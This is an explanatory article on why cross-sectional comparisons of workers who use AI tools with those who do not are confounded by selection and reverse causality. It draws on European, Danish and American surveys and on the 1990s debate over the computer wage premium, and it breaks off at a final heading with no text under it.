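# Selection of Workers into AI Use and the Problem of Reverse Causality in Cross-Sectional Studies

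## Why does a link between AI use and job change not show which caused which?

Selection into AI use occurs when the workers who take up AI tools already differ from other workers in ways related to their jobs or pay. A survey comparing users with non-users therefore mixes the effects of AI with these existing differences. One form of the problem is reverse causality, in which a change in a worker's job leads them to use AI. Cross-sectional studies are especially prone to this problem because they observe each worker only once, so they cannot establish whether the job change or the AI use came first.

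The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey asked workers in 35 countries whether they used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work and, separately, whether technology had removed some of their tasks or created new ones. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) compared AI users with non-users who were similar in country, age, sex, education, occupation, industry, computer use and several other respects. The AI users were about 13 percentage points more likely to say that technology had removed tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created some. Henseke does not conclude from these figures that AI is reshaping the jobs, because workers whose jobs were already changing may have been more likely to take up AI in the first place.

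The 13 points come from a regression, which fits an equation that predicts an outcome from several characteristics at once. The coefficient on AI use is the predicted difference between a user and a non-user who match on everything else in the equation. Henseke's coefficient for removed tasks is 0.129, estimated on 26,104 Europeans who use a computer at work. The standard error, here 0.021, measures how much such estimates vary from sample to sample. Adding and subtracting roughly two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.088 to 0.170. If researchers drew many samples and built an interval this way each time, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the value that the regression would give for the whole population. For created tasks, the coefficient is 0.101, with an interval of 0.060 to 0.142.

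Zero lies far outside both intervals, so chance is a poor explanation of the gap between users and non-users. But the intervals describe only the size of that gap, which could be real even if AI caused none of it.

### Four sources of the gap

AI use may cause the gap. For example, a worker who starts using a chatbot might stop drafting routine letters and check the chatbot's drafts instead.

Under reverse causality, new duties lead to AI use, as when an employee inherits a departed colleague's reports and turns to AI to get through them. The same ambiguity affects an early regression study from 1899, in which the statistician Udny Yule asked whether public assistance increased the number of paupers in England and concluded that it did. In *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, part of Causal Inference: The Mixtape, Cunningham re-runs the analysis on 32 English localities and finds that pauperism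 grew about 7.5 points faster where assistance grew 10 percentage points faster. Cunningham notes that Yule may have had the causality backwards, since rising poverty could have led communities to pay out more relief.

A confounder is a third factor that drives both AI use and the outcome. Henseke lists the likely ones: wider digitalisation of an occupation, a firm's investment in new work processes, and jobs that already give workers much discretion over their tasks. A firm that installs a new software system may rewrite its job descriptions and hand out AI licences in the same month. Its AI users would then report new tasks even if the AI tool had no effect on their work.

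The remaining possibility is reporting error. The survey's questions about tasks concerned technology in general. *A new world of work*, a first summary from Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey, reports that 43% of EU workers say technology created tasks for them, though only 12% use AI tools. Most of those answers must therefore come from people who do not report using AI. Answers about technology in general are easily mistaken for answers about AI, and even Eurofound's survey page presents them under the label "Use of AI". Workers who follow technology closely may also notice changes in their tasks more readily, or credit technology with changes that a new manager made.

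Random mistakes in reporting the outcome only add noise. The lecture chapter *Causal Inference and the Sources of Endogeneity* notes that such mistakes become a problem when they are related to the explanatory variable, as they would be if AI users gave technology too much credit. Mistakes in measuring AI use usually have a different effect. The survey counts only AI that workers are aware of, so some people who rely on AI built into other software appear as non-users. If that misclassification is unrelated to everything else, it shrinks the measured gap between users and non-users.

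### What the gap consists of

A small piece of notation makes the problem exact. Imagine two outcomes for every worker: Y₁, what the worker would report after using AI, and Y₀, what the same worker would report without it. The effect of AI on that worker is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe it, because each worker either uses AI or does not. For averages, though, the following always holds:

observed gap = (average Y₁ − Y₀ among users) + (average Y₀ among users − average Y₀ among non-users)

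The first bracket is the effect of AI on those who use it. The second is selection bias, the gap that would exist between the same two groups if nobody had AI. Angrist and Pischke set out this identity in *The Experimental Ideal* and illustrate it with hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, people rated their health on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. With almost 98,000 respondents, the gap was about 59 times its standard error. It is better explained by sick people going to hospital than by hospitals making people sick.

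Selection bias can also hide a benefit. Cunningham imagines ten patients and a perfect doctor who gives each one whichever treatment, surgery or chemotherapy, will make that patient live longer. Surgery adds an average of 4.4 years for those who receive it. Yet the surgery patients live 0.4 years less on average than the chemotherapy patients, because without surgery they would have lived 4.8 years less than that group. So when workers choose AI according to what they expect to gain from it, the difference in outcomes between users and non-users can have the opposite sign from AI's effect.

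Reporting error can fall into either bracket of the identity. If people who take up AI were always more attentive to technology, their extra reports of job change belong in the second bracket. But if using AI made them more attentive, the extra reports belong in the first and count as an "effect" of AI even though no task changed. A design that removed all selection would still leave the error in the first bracket.

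### A thousand workers and no effect

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workers, 400 have jobs that their employers are reorganising and 600 have stable jobs. In the reorganising jobs, 40% of workers use AI and 70% have new tasks. In the stable jobs, 10% use AI and 20% have new tasks. AI use has no effect on whether workers have new tasks, and within each kind of job, users and non-users are equally likely to have them.

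| | AI users | Users with new tasks | Non-users | Non-users with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganising jobs (400) | 160 | 112 | 240 | 168 |
| Stable jobs (600) | 60 | 12 | 540 | 108 |
| All workers (1,000) | 220 | 124 (56%) | 780 | 276 (35%) |

A survey of these workers would find new tasks among 56% of AI users and 35% of non-users. The whole 21-point gap is selection bias, and reorganisation is the confounder. *Causal Inference and the Sources of Endogeneity* gives the standard formula for this bias, which multiplies the confounder's effect on the outcome by the strength of its association with AI use. Reorganisation raises the chance of new tasks by 50 percentage points, and 73% of users are in reorganising jobs compared with 31% of non-users, a difference of 42 points. The bias is therefore 0.50 × 42, or 21 points.

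Other histories produce the same bottom row. In one, AI has a true effect. All 1,000 jobs are alike, AI spreads at random, and using it raises the chance of new tasks from 35% to 56%. In another, causality is reversed. 400 workers receive new tasks for reasons unrelated to AI, and 31% of them then take up AI to cope, compared with 16% of the other 600. This again yields 124 users and 276 non-users with new tasks. In a third, new tasks reach 56% of everyone, but about three in eight of the non-users who receive them don't report them. An analyst who knows only who uses AI and who reports new tasks cannot tell which of these histories occurred.

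Econometricians call such accounts observationally equivalent. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, traces the definition to the economist Tjalling Koopmans: two structures are equivalent when they produce the same distributions of outcomes, whatever values the outside variables take. A researcher needs an assumption or a different kind of data to choose between them.

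Better controls would remove the bias in this example if the survey recorded which jobs were being reorganised, because the table shows no gap between users and non-users within each row. Real surveys offer proxies such as occupation and industry, which are less effective. Suppose a proxy classifies 80% of workers correctly, regardless of their AI use and tasks. The gap between users and non-users would still be 14 points among workers it labels "reorganising" and 15 points among those it labels "stable", so controlling for it would remove only about a third of the bias. Henseke's long list of controls includes a count of other new digital tools, but no direct measure of whether the employer was already reorganising the job.

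### When the influence runs both ways

The example relies on a confounder. Reverse causality needs slightly different algebra, because AI use and job change may each affect the other. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who later won a Nobel Prize, opened up this subject with a 1943 article on the statistics of simultaneous equations. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *Trygve Haavelmo* lists the article as one of the two contributions for which he is remembered.

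Let Y stand for how much a worker's tasks have changed and A for how much the worker uses AI, both measured from their averages. Then write

Y = βA + u
A = γY + v

Here β is the effect of AI use on tasks, which we want to estimate, and γ is the effect of job change on AI use. The term u covers everything else that changes tasks, and v covers everything else that leads people to use AI, such as curiosity or a colleague's tip. We assume that u and v are independent, which rules out confounders and isolates reverse causality. We also assume that βγ is less than 1, so that the feedback dies down.

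Substituting each equation into the other gives

Y = (u + βv) / (1 − βγ)
A = (v + γu) / (1 − βγ)

Unless γ in the second line is zero, AI use (A) depends partly on the other causes of job change (u), so heavy AI users tend to be people whose tasks were changing for reasons other than AI.

As a sample grows, the coefficient from a regression of Y on A settles at the covariance of A and Y divided by the variance of A. Write σu² and σv² for the variances of u and v. Because u and v are independent, products of the two average out to zero. The covariance is then (βσv² + γσu²) / (1 − βγ)², and the variance of A is (σv² + γ²σu²) / (1 − βγ)². The common denominator cancels:

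limit of the coefficient = (βσv² + γσu²) / (σv² + γ²σu²)

If AI has no effect, so that β = 0, and γ = 0.5 with both variances equal to 1, the estimated coefficient still converges to 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. Stronger feedback can also make a small true effect look much larger. *Simultaneous Equation Regression and Causation* (Hess, 2007) gives an example in which the true coefficient is 0.1, the reverse coefficient is 2, and the regression estimate is 0.42.

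The formula is easier to interpret as a weighted average. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes its counterpart for central banks as a variance-weighted average of two slopes. Here the slopes are β, the true effect, and 1/γ, the reciprocal of the reverse effect. When γ = 0.5 and the variances are equal, β gets a weight of 0.8 and 1/γ, which is 2, gets a weight of 0.2. If β is zero, the average is again 0.4.

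Subtracting β from the limit leaves γσu²(1 − βγ) / (σv² + γ²σu²), which has the same sign as γ. If job change leads people to use AI, reverse causality therefore makes the estimate too high. In the central-bank case, the feedback is negative. The bank raises interest rates when inflation rises, and higher rates push inflation down, so a regression of interest rates on inflation understates how strongly the bank reacts.

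The bias need not be large, as Humberto Barreto points out in the encyclopedia entry *Simultaneous Equation Bias*. If the variance of v is four times that of u, because most differences in AI use have nothing to do with job change, the false 0.4 drops to about 0.12. But a cross-section does not show how much of the variation in AI use is unrelated to job change. The three relevant numbers it provides are the variance of Y, the variance of A and their covariance, but the model has four unknowns. For instance, the no-effect case above produces variances of 1 for Y and 1.25 for A, and a covariance of 0.5. So does a case with no reverse causality and a true effect of 0.4, if σu² is 0.8 and σv² is 1.25. When u and v follow bell curves, the two cases match in every other statistic too.

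### Why a larger sample does not help

Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of respondents, but the bias does not shrink, because the formula for the limit does not include sample size. In the no-effect case, a survey of 100 workers would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.56, and a survey of 10,000 would give one of about 0.38 to 0.42. Both intervals exclude the true value of zero, and the larger survey's narrower interval makes its wrong estimate look much more reliable.

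Barreto adds that including more explanatory variables in the single equation does not solve the problem either. If Eurofound had interviewed a hundred times as many people, the standard error on Henseke's 13-point estimate would have fallen from 0.021 to about 0.002. That would pin down the gap between European AI users and non-users to within half a percentage point, but it would not show how much of the gap existed before the users started using AI.

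## Which workers take up AI tools, and were their jobs already changing?

Workers start using AI for different reasons. Some have the education to learn new tools quickly, some have an employer who urges them to try a chatbot, and some have just started an unfamiliar job. If any of these reasons also affects workers' tasks or pay, it biases a comparison of users with non-users.

### How many workers use AI

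Henseke finds that 12% of workers in the 35 European countries used AI at work in 2024, with national shares ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Most of these answers were collected in the first half of that year, and the levels are now out of date. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) puts use in the United States at 45% of workers in May 2026. Another American survey, reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), found a share in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of 2025.

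Later European figures are harder to compare. Henseke cites a telephone survey from 2024 and 2025 in which 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" for work in the past year, but that phrase covers more than chatbots. Figures for 2025 from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, imply that about 15% of Europeans aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work, but this age group includes people without jobs.

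Take-up was much faster in some occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* that about 40% of Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including journalists, teachers and software developers, had used ChatGPT for work by November 2023. To check whether AI enthusiasts were more likely to answer the survey, they randomly varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes drew more respondents, but the additional respondents reported about the same ChatGPT use as the others.

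### Exposure explains part of the pattern

Henseke scores each occupation by the share of its jobs that are highly exposed to generative AI, using a language model's ratings of which tasks AI could speed up. Nearly 25% of workers in the most exposed fifth of the workforce used AI, compared with 1.5% in the least exposed fifth.

Among workers similar in country, age, sex and whether they were born abroad, AI use is 10.1 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in their occupation's exposure to AI. Controlling for education, seniority and computer use reduces this difference to 6.6 points, and adding employment status, workplace size and industry reduces it to 4.9. About half of the original difference therefore reflects the kinds of people and workplaces found in exposed occupations.

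Exposure also fails to explain wide differences in AI use between people who do similar work. In the American data, various exposure scores account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Bick and colleagues also asked about specific tasks, such as preparing research reports, and found that no more than 70% of the workers who do each task use AI. So even after a study controls for occupation or exposure, there could still be a lot of selection among colleagues with the same job title.

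### The routes and their likely biases

The table lists the likely direction of bias when a comparison of users with non-users ignores each route. "Too high" means the estimate would be more positive than AI's true effect. These directions are inferences from how each route works, not measurements.

| Route into AI use | Estimated effect on task change | Estimated effect on pay |
|---|---|---|
| More education | Too high | Too high |
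| Younger age | Unclear | Too low for pay levels, too high for pay growth |
| Being male | Unclear | Too high |
| Abstract work, discretion, a say in decisions | Too high | Too high |
| Employer encouragement | Too high | Too high |
| Recent move into a new occupation | Too high | Unclear |
| Wider digital investment | Too high | Too high |
| Job under threat | Too high for removed tasks, unclear for new ones | Too low |

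### Education, age and gender

In the December 2024 wave of Hartley and colleagues' survey, nearly half of American workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 37% of those whose education ended with a college degree and about 20% of those who had finished high school but not college. Use also rose with income, from about 20% of workers earning under $50,000 a year to nearly 50% of those earning over $200,000. Using AI did not cause these differences in education, so a raw comparison of pay between users and non-users would attribute some of the effect of education to AI.

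Younger workers use AI more. They usually earn less than older colleagues, but their pay tends to grow faster, so the table gives two directions for age.

In Henseke's data, 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used AI. Controlling for education and seniority widens the gap to 5.6 percentage points, because women's qualifications and experience would predict higher use among them. Adding the full set of controls, including occupation and industry, reduces it to 4.0 points. The gap is concentrated in the most exposed occupations, where men were 7.5 points more likely than women to use AI. Henseke cites later research that found much smaller gender differences by late 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

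### Job content and a say in decisions

Henseke also tested whether AI use rises more steeply with exposure for some workers, such as graduates, than for others. The test covers 28,007 employees and compares people within the same broad occupation, who all have the same exposure score.

Nearly all the characteristics steepen the gradient when tested one at a time. When they are all included in a single equation, three besides gender remain statistically significant. A degree adds 2.7 percentage points to the gradient, a one-standard-deviation increase in abstract tasks adds 1.9, and the same increase in influence over organisational decisions adds 1.6. The estimate for discretion over the order, method and speed of one's work drops from 1.7 points to 0.4, and the estimate for large workplaces halves to 1.2. Henseke's estimate for recent training is still 2.7 points, so training may matter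 as much as a degree, but the standard error is larger and the estimate cannot be distinguished from zero.

Two of these characteristics are closely tied to job change. The measure of abstract tasks includes learning new things and dealing with unforeseen problems, which are both common when a job is changing. The measure of influence includes involvement in improving work processes, and people who redesign processes are likely to see their own tasks change, with or without AI. Henseke's 13-point and 10-point gaps in task change come from an equation that controls for neither measure, so part of each gap could come from these differences between users and non-users in the same occupation.

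In the United States, too, Bick and colleagues find that workers tend to have a lot of autonomy in occupations where AI use is higher than exposure predicts. AI use is lower than predicted in clerical occupations, and the researchers suggest that modest technology skills, compliance rules and data privacy may hold these workers back.

### What employers do

Workers can take up a chatbot without their employer's help. Henseke cites a German study by Arntz and colleagues (2026), which used linked data from employers and employees and found that workers were adopting AI informally, on their own initiative. Education and job complexity were the strongest individual predictors of use.

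In Denmark, chatbot use was more common among workers whose employers encouraged it or provided a chatbot or training. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in the same 11 exposed occupations. Where employers did none of these things, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work at least once, and 7% used one daily. The share who had ever used one was 57% where employers only provided a chatbot, 69% where they only provided training, and 76% where they only encouraged use. Where employers did all three, 93% had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. These figures adjust for occupation, age, gender and experience.

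Younger, more productive and privately owned firms are somewhat more likely to encourage AI use. But the firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard observe explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so many similar-looking firms have made different choices. Comparing workers by their employer's policy is therefore more promising than comparing them by their own choice to use AI. Employers still do not choose these policies at random, and their choices may reflect plans, such as a reorganisation of the firm, that these characteristics would not capture.

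Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the firms with most to gain from AI may be the ones that encourage it, and that managers may encourage the employees who would benefit most. To address the second possibility, they replaced each worker's report of encouragement with colleagues' reports, and their results largely held. But colleagues would also report encouragement at a firm that was promoting AI as part of a reorganisation already under way.

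### The Roy model

Humlum and Vestergaard interpret these figures with a model named after the economist Andrew Roy, who wrote about self-selection and earnings in 1951. In the model, people adopt AI when their own gain is at least as large as the burden of adopting it, which can include learning to write prompts, checking the answers and worrying about whether the employer approves.

Suppose we rank workers from 0 to 1 by how much they would gain, starting with those who would gain most. Let i be a worker's position in the ranking, and measure both gain and cost in minutes a day:

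gain = 60 − 60i
cost = 30 + 15i

The first worker gains 60 minutes and gives up 30, so that worker adopts. Further down the ranking, workers gain less and give up more, until both amounts reach 36 minutes at i = 0.4. The top 40% of workers therefore adopt, and their gains fall evenly from 60 minutes to 36, averaging 48.

Now suppose the employer encourages AI use, which removes the fixed 30 minutes from everyone's cost. Gain and cost now meet at i = 0.8, so adoption doubles to 80%. The newcomers gain between 36 and 12 minutes, an average of 24, and the average among all users falls from 48 to 36. Existing users gain as much as before, but the average falls because the lower cost draws in people with less to gain, for whom AI had not been worth using.

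Encouragement could instead make AI more useful, for instance if managers show people better ways to use it. If everyone's potential gain rises by 30 minutes and costs stay the same, 80% again adopt, and the average gain among users is 66 minutes. That is only 18 minutes above the original 48, because the new users gain less than the original users and lower the average.

In the Danish survey, users whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported larger benefits. About 70% of users said that chatbots saved them time where employers took no initiative, and the share was almost 9 percentage points higher where employers encouraged use but did nothing else. If encouragement only lowered the barriers to use, the model would predict smaller average gains, so Humlum and Vestergaard infer that it also raised the benefits. This inference is weaker if firms with more to gain from AI were more likely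 to encourage it.

In the model, users gain more than the average worker would, so even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on users would overstate its effect on the whole workforce. In the first case above, the average gain is 48 minutes for users but would be 30 if everyone had to adopt. Selection bias is a separate problem that depends on what users' jobs and pay would have been without AI. If educated, well-paid workers find AI easiest to learn, users would have earned more anyway, and comparing their pay with that of non-users overstates the benefit. If inexperienced, lower-paid workers gain most, as several experiments cited by Humlum and Vestergaard suggest, the comparison can understate the benefit.

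Reverse causality fits into the same model. A worker at i = 0.6 in the original example would gain 24 minutes from using AI but lose 39, and so does not use it. If this worker takes over some unfamiliar reports on which AI would save 20 minutes a day, the gain rises to 44 minutes and the worker adopts AI. A later survey would show an AI user with new tasks, even though the new tasks came first.

### New occupations and new systems

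Switching occupations is a larger change of the same kind. Since ChatGPT's launch, Danish chatbot users have been more likely than non-users to switch occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard note that chatbots may help people enter new fields, or that people who have just switched may find chatbots especially useful. In the second case, a survey would record the duties of the new job, and researchers could mistake them for an effect of AI.

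Wider digital investment can affect many workers at once. In Henseke's data, AI use rises more steeply with exposure in countries where more people use computers almost all the time (correlation 0.88). Workers' reports of AI use also closely track firms' reports across industries and countries. Henseke cannot tell whether firms' investment leads workers to use AI, workers' use leads firms to invest, or both follow from conditions such as an industry's digital infrastructure.

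French records show that the digital differences between firms can be long-standing. *Human after all* (Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues, 2025) studied AI use in 2018, when firms mostly used AI for prediction and classification, not chatbots. Engineers in information and communication technology (ICT) made up 6.04% of staff at firms that used AI and 1.45% at other firms. Firms that used AI were also more likely to have fast broadband (22% against 12%) and customer relationship management software (41% against 26%).

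A firm might hire engineers because it has adopted AI or plans to. To guard against this, Fontanelli and colleagues used firms' staffing in 2011, before AI had spread widely among businesses, to predict their staffing in 2018. They estimate that a 10-point higher share of ICT engineers raises the probability of using AI by about 1.5 points. No other occupational group they examined had a clear effect. The early date makes it unlikely that AI use caused the hiring. It does less to rule out a lasting difference between firms, such as an enthusiasm for technology that led a firm to hire engineers before 2011 and to buy AI later.

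### Workers whose jobs are under threat

Most of these routes make AI look better for pay than it is, but fear of losing a job could have the opposite effect. Suppose workers in declining jobs use AI to keep up, and without it their pay would have grown 3 percentage points less than other people's. If AI adds 2 points to their pay growth, their pay still grows 1 point less than other people's, and a simple comparison would make AI look harmful. Their employers may also be removing tasks for other reasons, which would inflate the estimated effect of AI on task removal.

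Hartley and colleagues report that American workers who use AI on the job put their chance of losing that job to AI within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among non-users. Fear also rises with hours of use, even among people in the same broad occupation and demographic group. The authors think workers learn how much of their job AI can do by using it. But people who already feared for their jobs may have turned to AI more. The survey cannot rule this out because it does not record how worried users were before they started.

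Workers' fears are also poor evidence that their jobs are in decline. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations as generative AI spread. They showed that AI users are more worried than non-users, but not that users' jobs were disappearing before they started using AI.

### Were the jobs already changing?

Most evidence on adoption shows only that users differ from non-users. Henseke's survey measured AI use and influence over decisions in the same interview, so some workers may have gained influence because they were good with AI. A degree usually comes before AI use, but it does not mean a worker's job was already changing.

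To find out whether jobs were already changing, researchers need earlier observations of the same workers or firms. Fontanelli and colleagues followed firms' staffing from 2010 to 2019. After adjusting for industry, firms that used AI in 2018 already had a share of ICT engineers about 3 percentage points higher than other firms in 2010, but the difference did not grow significantly before 2018. This result concerns an earlier kind of AI, and the data do not show exactly when each firm adopted it. A firm could also change what its engineers do without changing how many it employs.

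The clearest sign of change before adoption is in the Danish payroll records. Before ChatGPT appeared, future chatbot users already had higher pay and slightly faster pay growth. The faster growth might come from new responsibilities, but it might also come from age, ability or a thriving employer. Neither the Danish nor the French records list the tasks people did before they began using AI, so the evidence that those tasks were already changing is indirect.

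## What did the dispute over computers and wages show about selection?

When computers spread through workplaces in the 1980s, the people who used them earned more than those who didn't. Economists argued for more than twenty years about whether computers raised pay or better-paid workers got computers first. They tried many of the methods of correcting for selection that researchers now use to study AI.

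### Krueger's premium

*How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger 1991; journal version 1993) used a large American household survey. The share of workers using a computer on the job rose from 24.6% in October 1984 to 37.4% in October 1989. Users earned 32% more per hour than non-users in 1984 and 38% more in 1989. Among workers with similar education, experience and other characteristics, the premium was 18.5% in 1984 and 20.6% in 1989. The 1989 premium fell to 13.9% after also accounting for 44 occupational groups, and to 11.4% after adding 48 industry groups.

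Krueger worried that employers might give computers to their ablest workers, and checked for this in several ways. If the wage premium came from a trait that draws people to computers anywhere, people who used one only at home should have earned about as much extra as those who used one only at work. In 1989 the premium was about 7% for those who used one only at home and about 18% for those who used one only at work. In a separate survey of young high-school graduates, the premium was about 12% after controlling for test scores, grades and parents' education. And as more people got computers, the average ability of users should have fallen and lowered the premium, but the premium rose slightly.

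Krueger also looked at secretaries, who all do roughly the same job. Those with computers earned 6% more in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. Temporary employment agencies in four cities quoted an average of $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them.

Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay by 10 to 15%. If so, the spread of computers could explain a third to a half of the growth in the return to education from 1984 to 1989.

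### The pencil test

DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, repeated the analysis with three German surveys, each covering slightly under 30,000 workers. The surveys recorded many of the tools people used at work, so DiNardo and Pischke could replace computer use in the equation with use of a calculator, a telephone or a pencil.

The table gives the differences in pay in log points. A difference of 0.112 log points means about 12% higher pay. The wage regressions control for education, experience, sex, marital status and a few other characteristics. The figures in brackets come from regressions that also control for detailed occupation.

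| Used at work | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.112 (0.025) | 0.157 (0.076) | 0.171 (0.083) |
| Calculator | 0.088 (0.027) | 0.128 (0.062) | 0.129 (0.054) |
| Telephone | 0.131 (0.060) | 0.115 (0.059) | 0.136 (0.072) |
| Pen or pencil | 0.122 (0.054) | 0.112 (0.055) | 0.127 (0.050) |
| Works sitting down | 0.105 (0.042) | 0.102 (0.036) | not asked |

A pencil is very unlikely to raise anyone's pay by 13%. More plausibly, people who use any of these tools tend to have office jobs, which pay more than other jobs and attract people with different skills. Workers who used hammers, screwdrivers and similar hand tools earned about 10% less than others, which fits this explanation.

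Controlling for occupation removed between half and three-quarters of each premium, but a pencil premium of about 5% remained. So people in the same occupation still differed in ways that affected both the tools they used and their pay.

The pencil serves as a placebo. If an equation produces a large wage premium for a tool that almost certainly has no effect on pay, a similar premium for computers is not good evidence that computers raise pay. The pencil premium is presumably all selection bias, while the computer premium could be any mixture of selection bias and effect.

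The test does not show the proportions of that mixture. Selection into computer use may be stronger or weaker than selection into pencil use, so subtracting one premium from the other would not give the effect of computers. DiNardo and Pischke say that their result does not rule out a real return to computer use for some workers. When they put all the tools into one equation, the computer premium was still 0.126 log points in 1991/92, compared with 0.036 for pencils.

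The American evidence is mixed. In Krueger's sample of young high-school graduates, DiNardo and Pischke found a calculator premium of only about 2%, a fifth of the computer premium. Handel found a pattern closer to the German one in *Computers and the Wage Structure*, using a 1991 survey of American workers of all ages. The survey covered eight tasks, including computer use, writing and arithmetic. People who did any one of them every day earned, on average, roughly 21% more than people who never did it. The premium for reading or using letters was about 30%.

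Controlling for the other seven tasks cut Handel's computer premium from 0.215 to 0.127 log points, and adding occupation, industry and job tenure cut it to 0.073. But if computers lead people to write more or help them enter better-paid occupations, these controls remove part of the effect that Handel wanted to measure.

### Krueger's checks reconsidered

DiNardo and Pischke also argued that most of Krueger's checks for selection could not detect it. In the sample of young high-school graduates, people with higher test scores earned slightly less and grades were unrelated to pay, so these variables did not measure whatever employers were rewarding. In equations for the 1979 German survey that also included computer skills, controlling for school grades and father's occupation reduced the pencil premium only from 0.106 to 0.096 log points. Because these controls left most of the pencil premium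 in place, they offer little protection against selection into computer use.

This bears directly on surveys of AI use. An estimate may change little as researchers add controls because those controls are poor measures of whatever drives selection, yet researchers often find that stability reassuring.

Krueger's comparison of home and work use has a similar weakness, because using a computer at work may be a better sign of ability than using one at home. Higher pay could also have led people to buy home computers. To illustrate this reverse causality, DiNardo and Pischke looked at video recorders, which were expensive in the mid-1980s and unlikely to make anyone more productive. Young workers who used one at home earned about 4% more, presumably because better-paid people were more likely to buy one.

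A rising premium is not good evidence against selection either. Krueger assumed that computers spread from abler workers to less able ones. DiNardo and Pischke pointed out that a few specialists used the early mainframes, and that personal computers may have reached highly paid managers only later. The general return to skill was also rising in the United States, which would increase the premium for any tool that skilled people used.

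Krueger had also found that pay grew faster in occupations where computer use grew faster. DiNardo and Pischke roughly reproduced this result, but it disappeared once they controlled for each occupation's average schooling in 1984. Pay was rising faster in occupations with more educated workers, and computers were spreading there too.

The evidence on secretaries is harder to explain by selection, and DiNardo and Pischke's point-by-point reply does not mention it. Employers who bought computers for their secretaries may have paid better anyway, but that would not explain the agencies' quotes, which suggest that computer skills had a market price, at least for secretaries in 1991.

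### Knowing how to use a computer

If computer skills are scarce, employers should compete for people who have them, and those people should earn more whether or not their current job involves a computer. DiNardo and Pischke could test this with the 1979 German survey because it recorded both computer skills and computer use. About three in five workers with the skills did not use a computer at work.

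When the equation included both knowledge of computers and use of them, knowledge raised predicted pay by 0.124 log points, while use raised it by only 0.041. With controls for occupation, the figures were 0.056 for knowledge and 0.002 for use.

Employers have little reason to pay extra for computer skills that a job does not require, so DiNardo and Pischke infer that people who had learned computing by 1979 probably had some other quality, such as initiative, that employers valued. If so, that quality could also explain why computer users earned more. Pencil users still earned about 5% more than other workers with the same computer knowledge and occupation.

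The result did not replicate in the American sample of young workers, where the wage premium was associated entirely with using a computer and not with knowing how to use one. DiNardo and Pischke suggest that people two to four years out of school may not yet have found jobs that reward their skills. They may be right, but that leaves one survey from 1979 as the only support for the knowledge test.

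### Following the same workers

A more direct approach is to check what computer users earned before they had computers. Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999) did this in *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*, using French data that followed workers and linked them to their firms. Computer users earned 15 to 20% more than non-users, but they were already better paid before they started using computers. The estimated return to computer use itself was about 2%. In a 1997 version, they calculated that the return could not exceed 4%, even allowing for errors in the data.

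On these figures, selection accounted for about nine-tenths of the French premium, and for at least about three-quarters even if the return was 4%. Kramarz and Gollac (1997), in *Computers*, used surveys and interviews with workers and also found that users were better paid before they started using computers, as future chatbot users were in the Danish payroll records.

Employers contribute to selection too. In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited, Again*, Dostie and colleagues analysed North American data on workers and their workplaces. They estimated a wage premium for computer use of nearly 4% after allowing for lasting, unmeasured differences between workers and between workplaces. Ignoring either kind of difference more than doubled the estimate, so a study that corrects only for differences between workers can still greatly overstate the premium.

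### Do the effects differ between people?

The British evidence is less clear. *Computer Use and Earnings in Britain* (Dolton and Makepeace, 2004) used data from 1991 and 2000 on the pay and computer use of people born in Great Britain during one week of 1958. In each year, men who used computers earned roughly 13–16% more than similar men who did not. But when Dolton and Makepeace related changes in men's pay to changes in their computer use, the estimate fell to 1.5%, which they could not distinguish from zero. For women, it fell much less, from 10–12% to about 8%.

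Dolton and Makepeace argue that the low figure for men is misleading. An estimate based on changes in computer use depends on people who started or stopped, and most British users did neither. They therefore divided workers into four groups. The table shows, in log points, how much more three groups of men earned than men who used a computer in neither year.

| Men's computer use at work | 1991 | 2000 |
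|---|---|---|
| In both years | 0.183 | 0.214 |
| Only in 2000 | 0.079 | 0.093 |
| Only in 1991 | 0.109 | 0.054 |

Men who used a computer only in 2000 were already earning about 8% more in 1991, and their advantage barely grew after they started, so nearly all of it looks like selection. Men who used computers in both years had a much larger advantage. Dolton and Makepeace assume that 8 to 9 percentage points of it came from the same unmeasured qualities that the later starters had, and attribute the other 11 to 13 points to computers.

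The argument depends mostly on that assumption. If employers gave computers to their best workers first, men who had one by 1991 were probably more able than men who got one later. Selection could then also explain their larger wage premium.

The men who stopped using computers offer some independent support, since they lost about half of their pay advantage, and Dolton and Makepeace could not distinguish what remained in 2000 from zero. But these men made up only about 4% of the sample, or roughly 110 men, and their earnings had grown less than a fifth as much as other men's. A man who lost a good job could have lost both his computer and his higher pay, without one loss causing the other.

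The women's results are more consistent with a real effect of computer use on pay. Women who started using computers between the two surveys had no clear pay advantage in 1991, but earned about 15% more than non-users in 2000. But a move to a better job could have led to both the computer use and the pay rise.

### The pencil premium disappears

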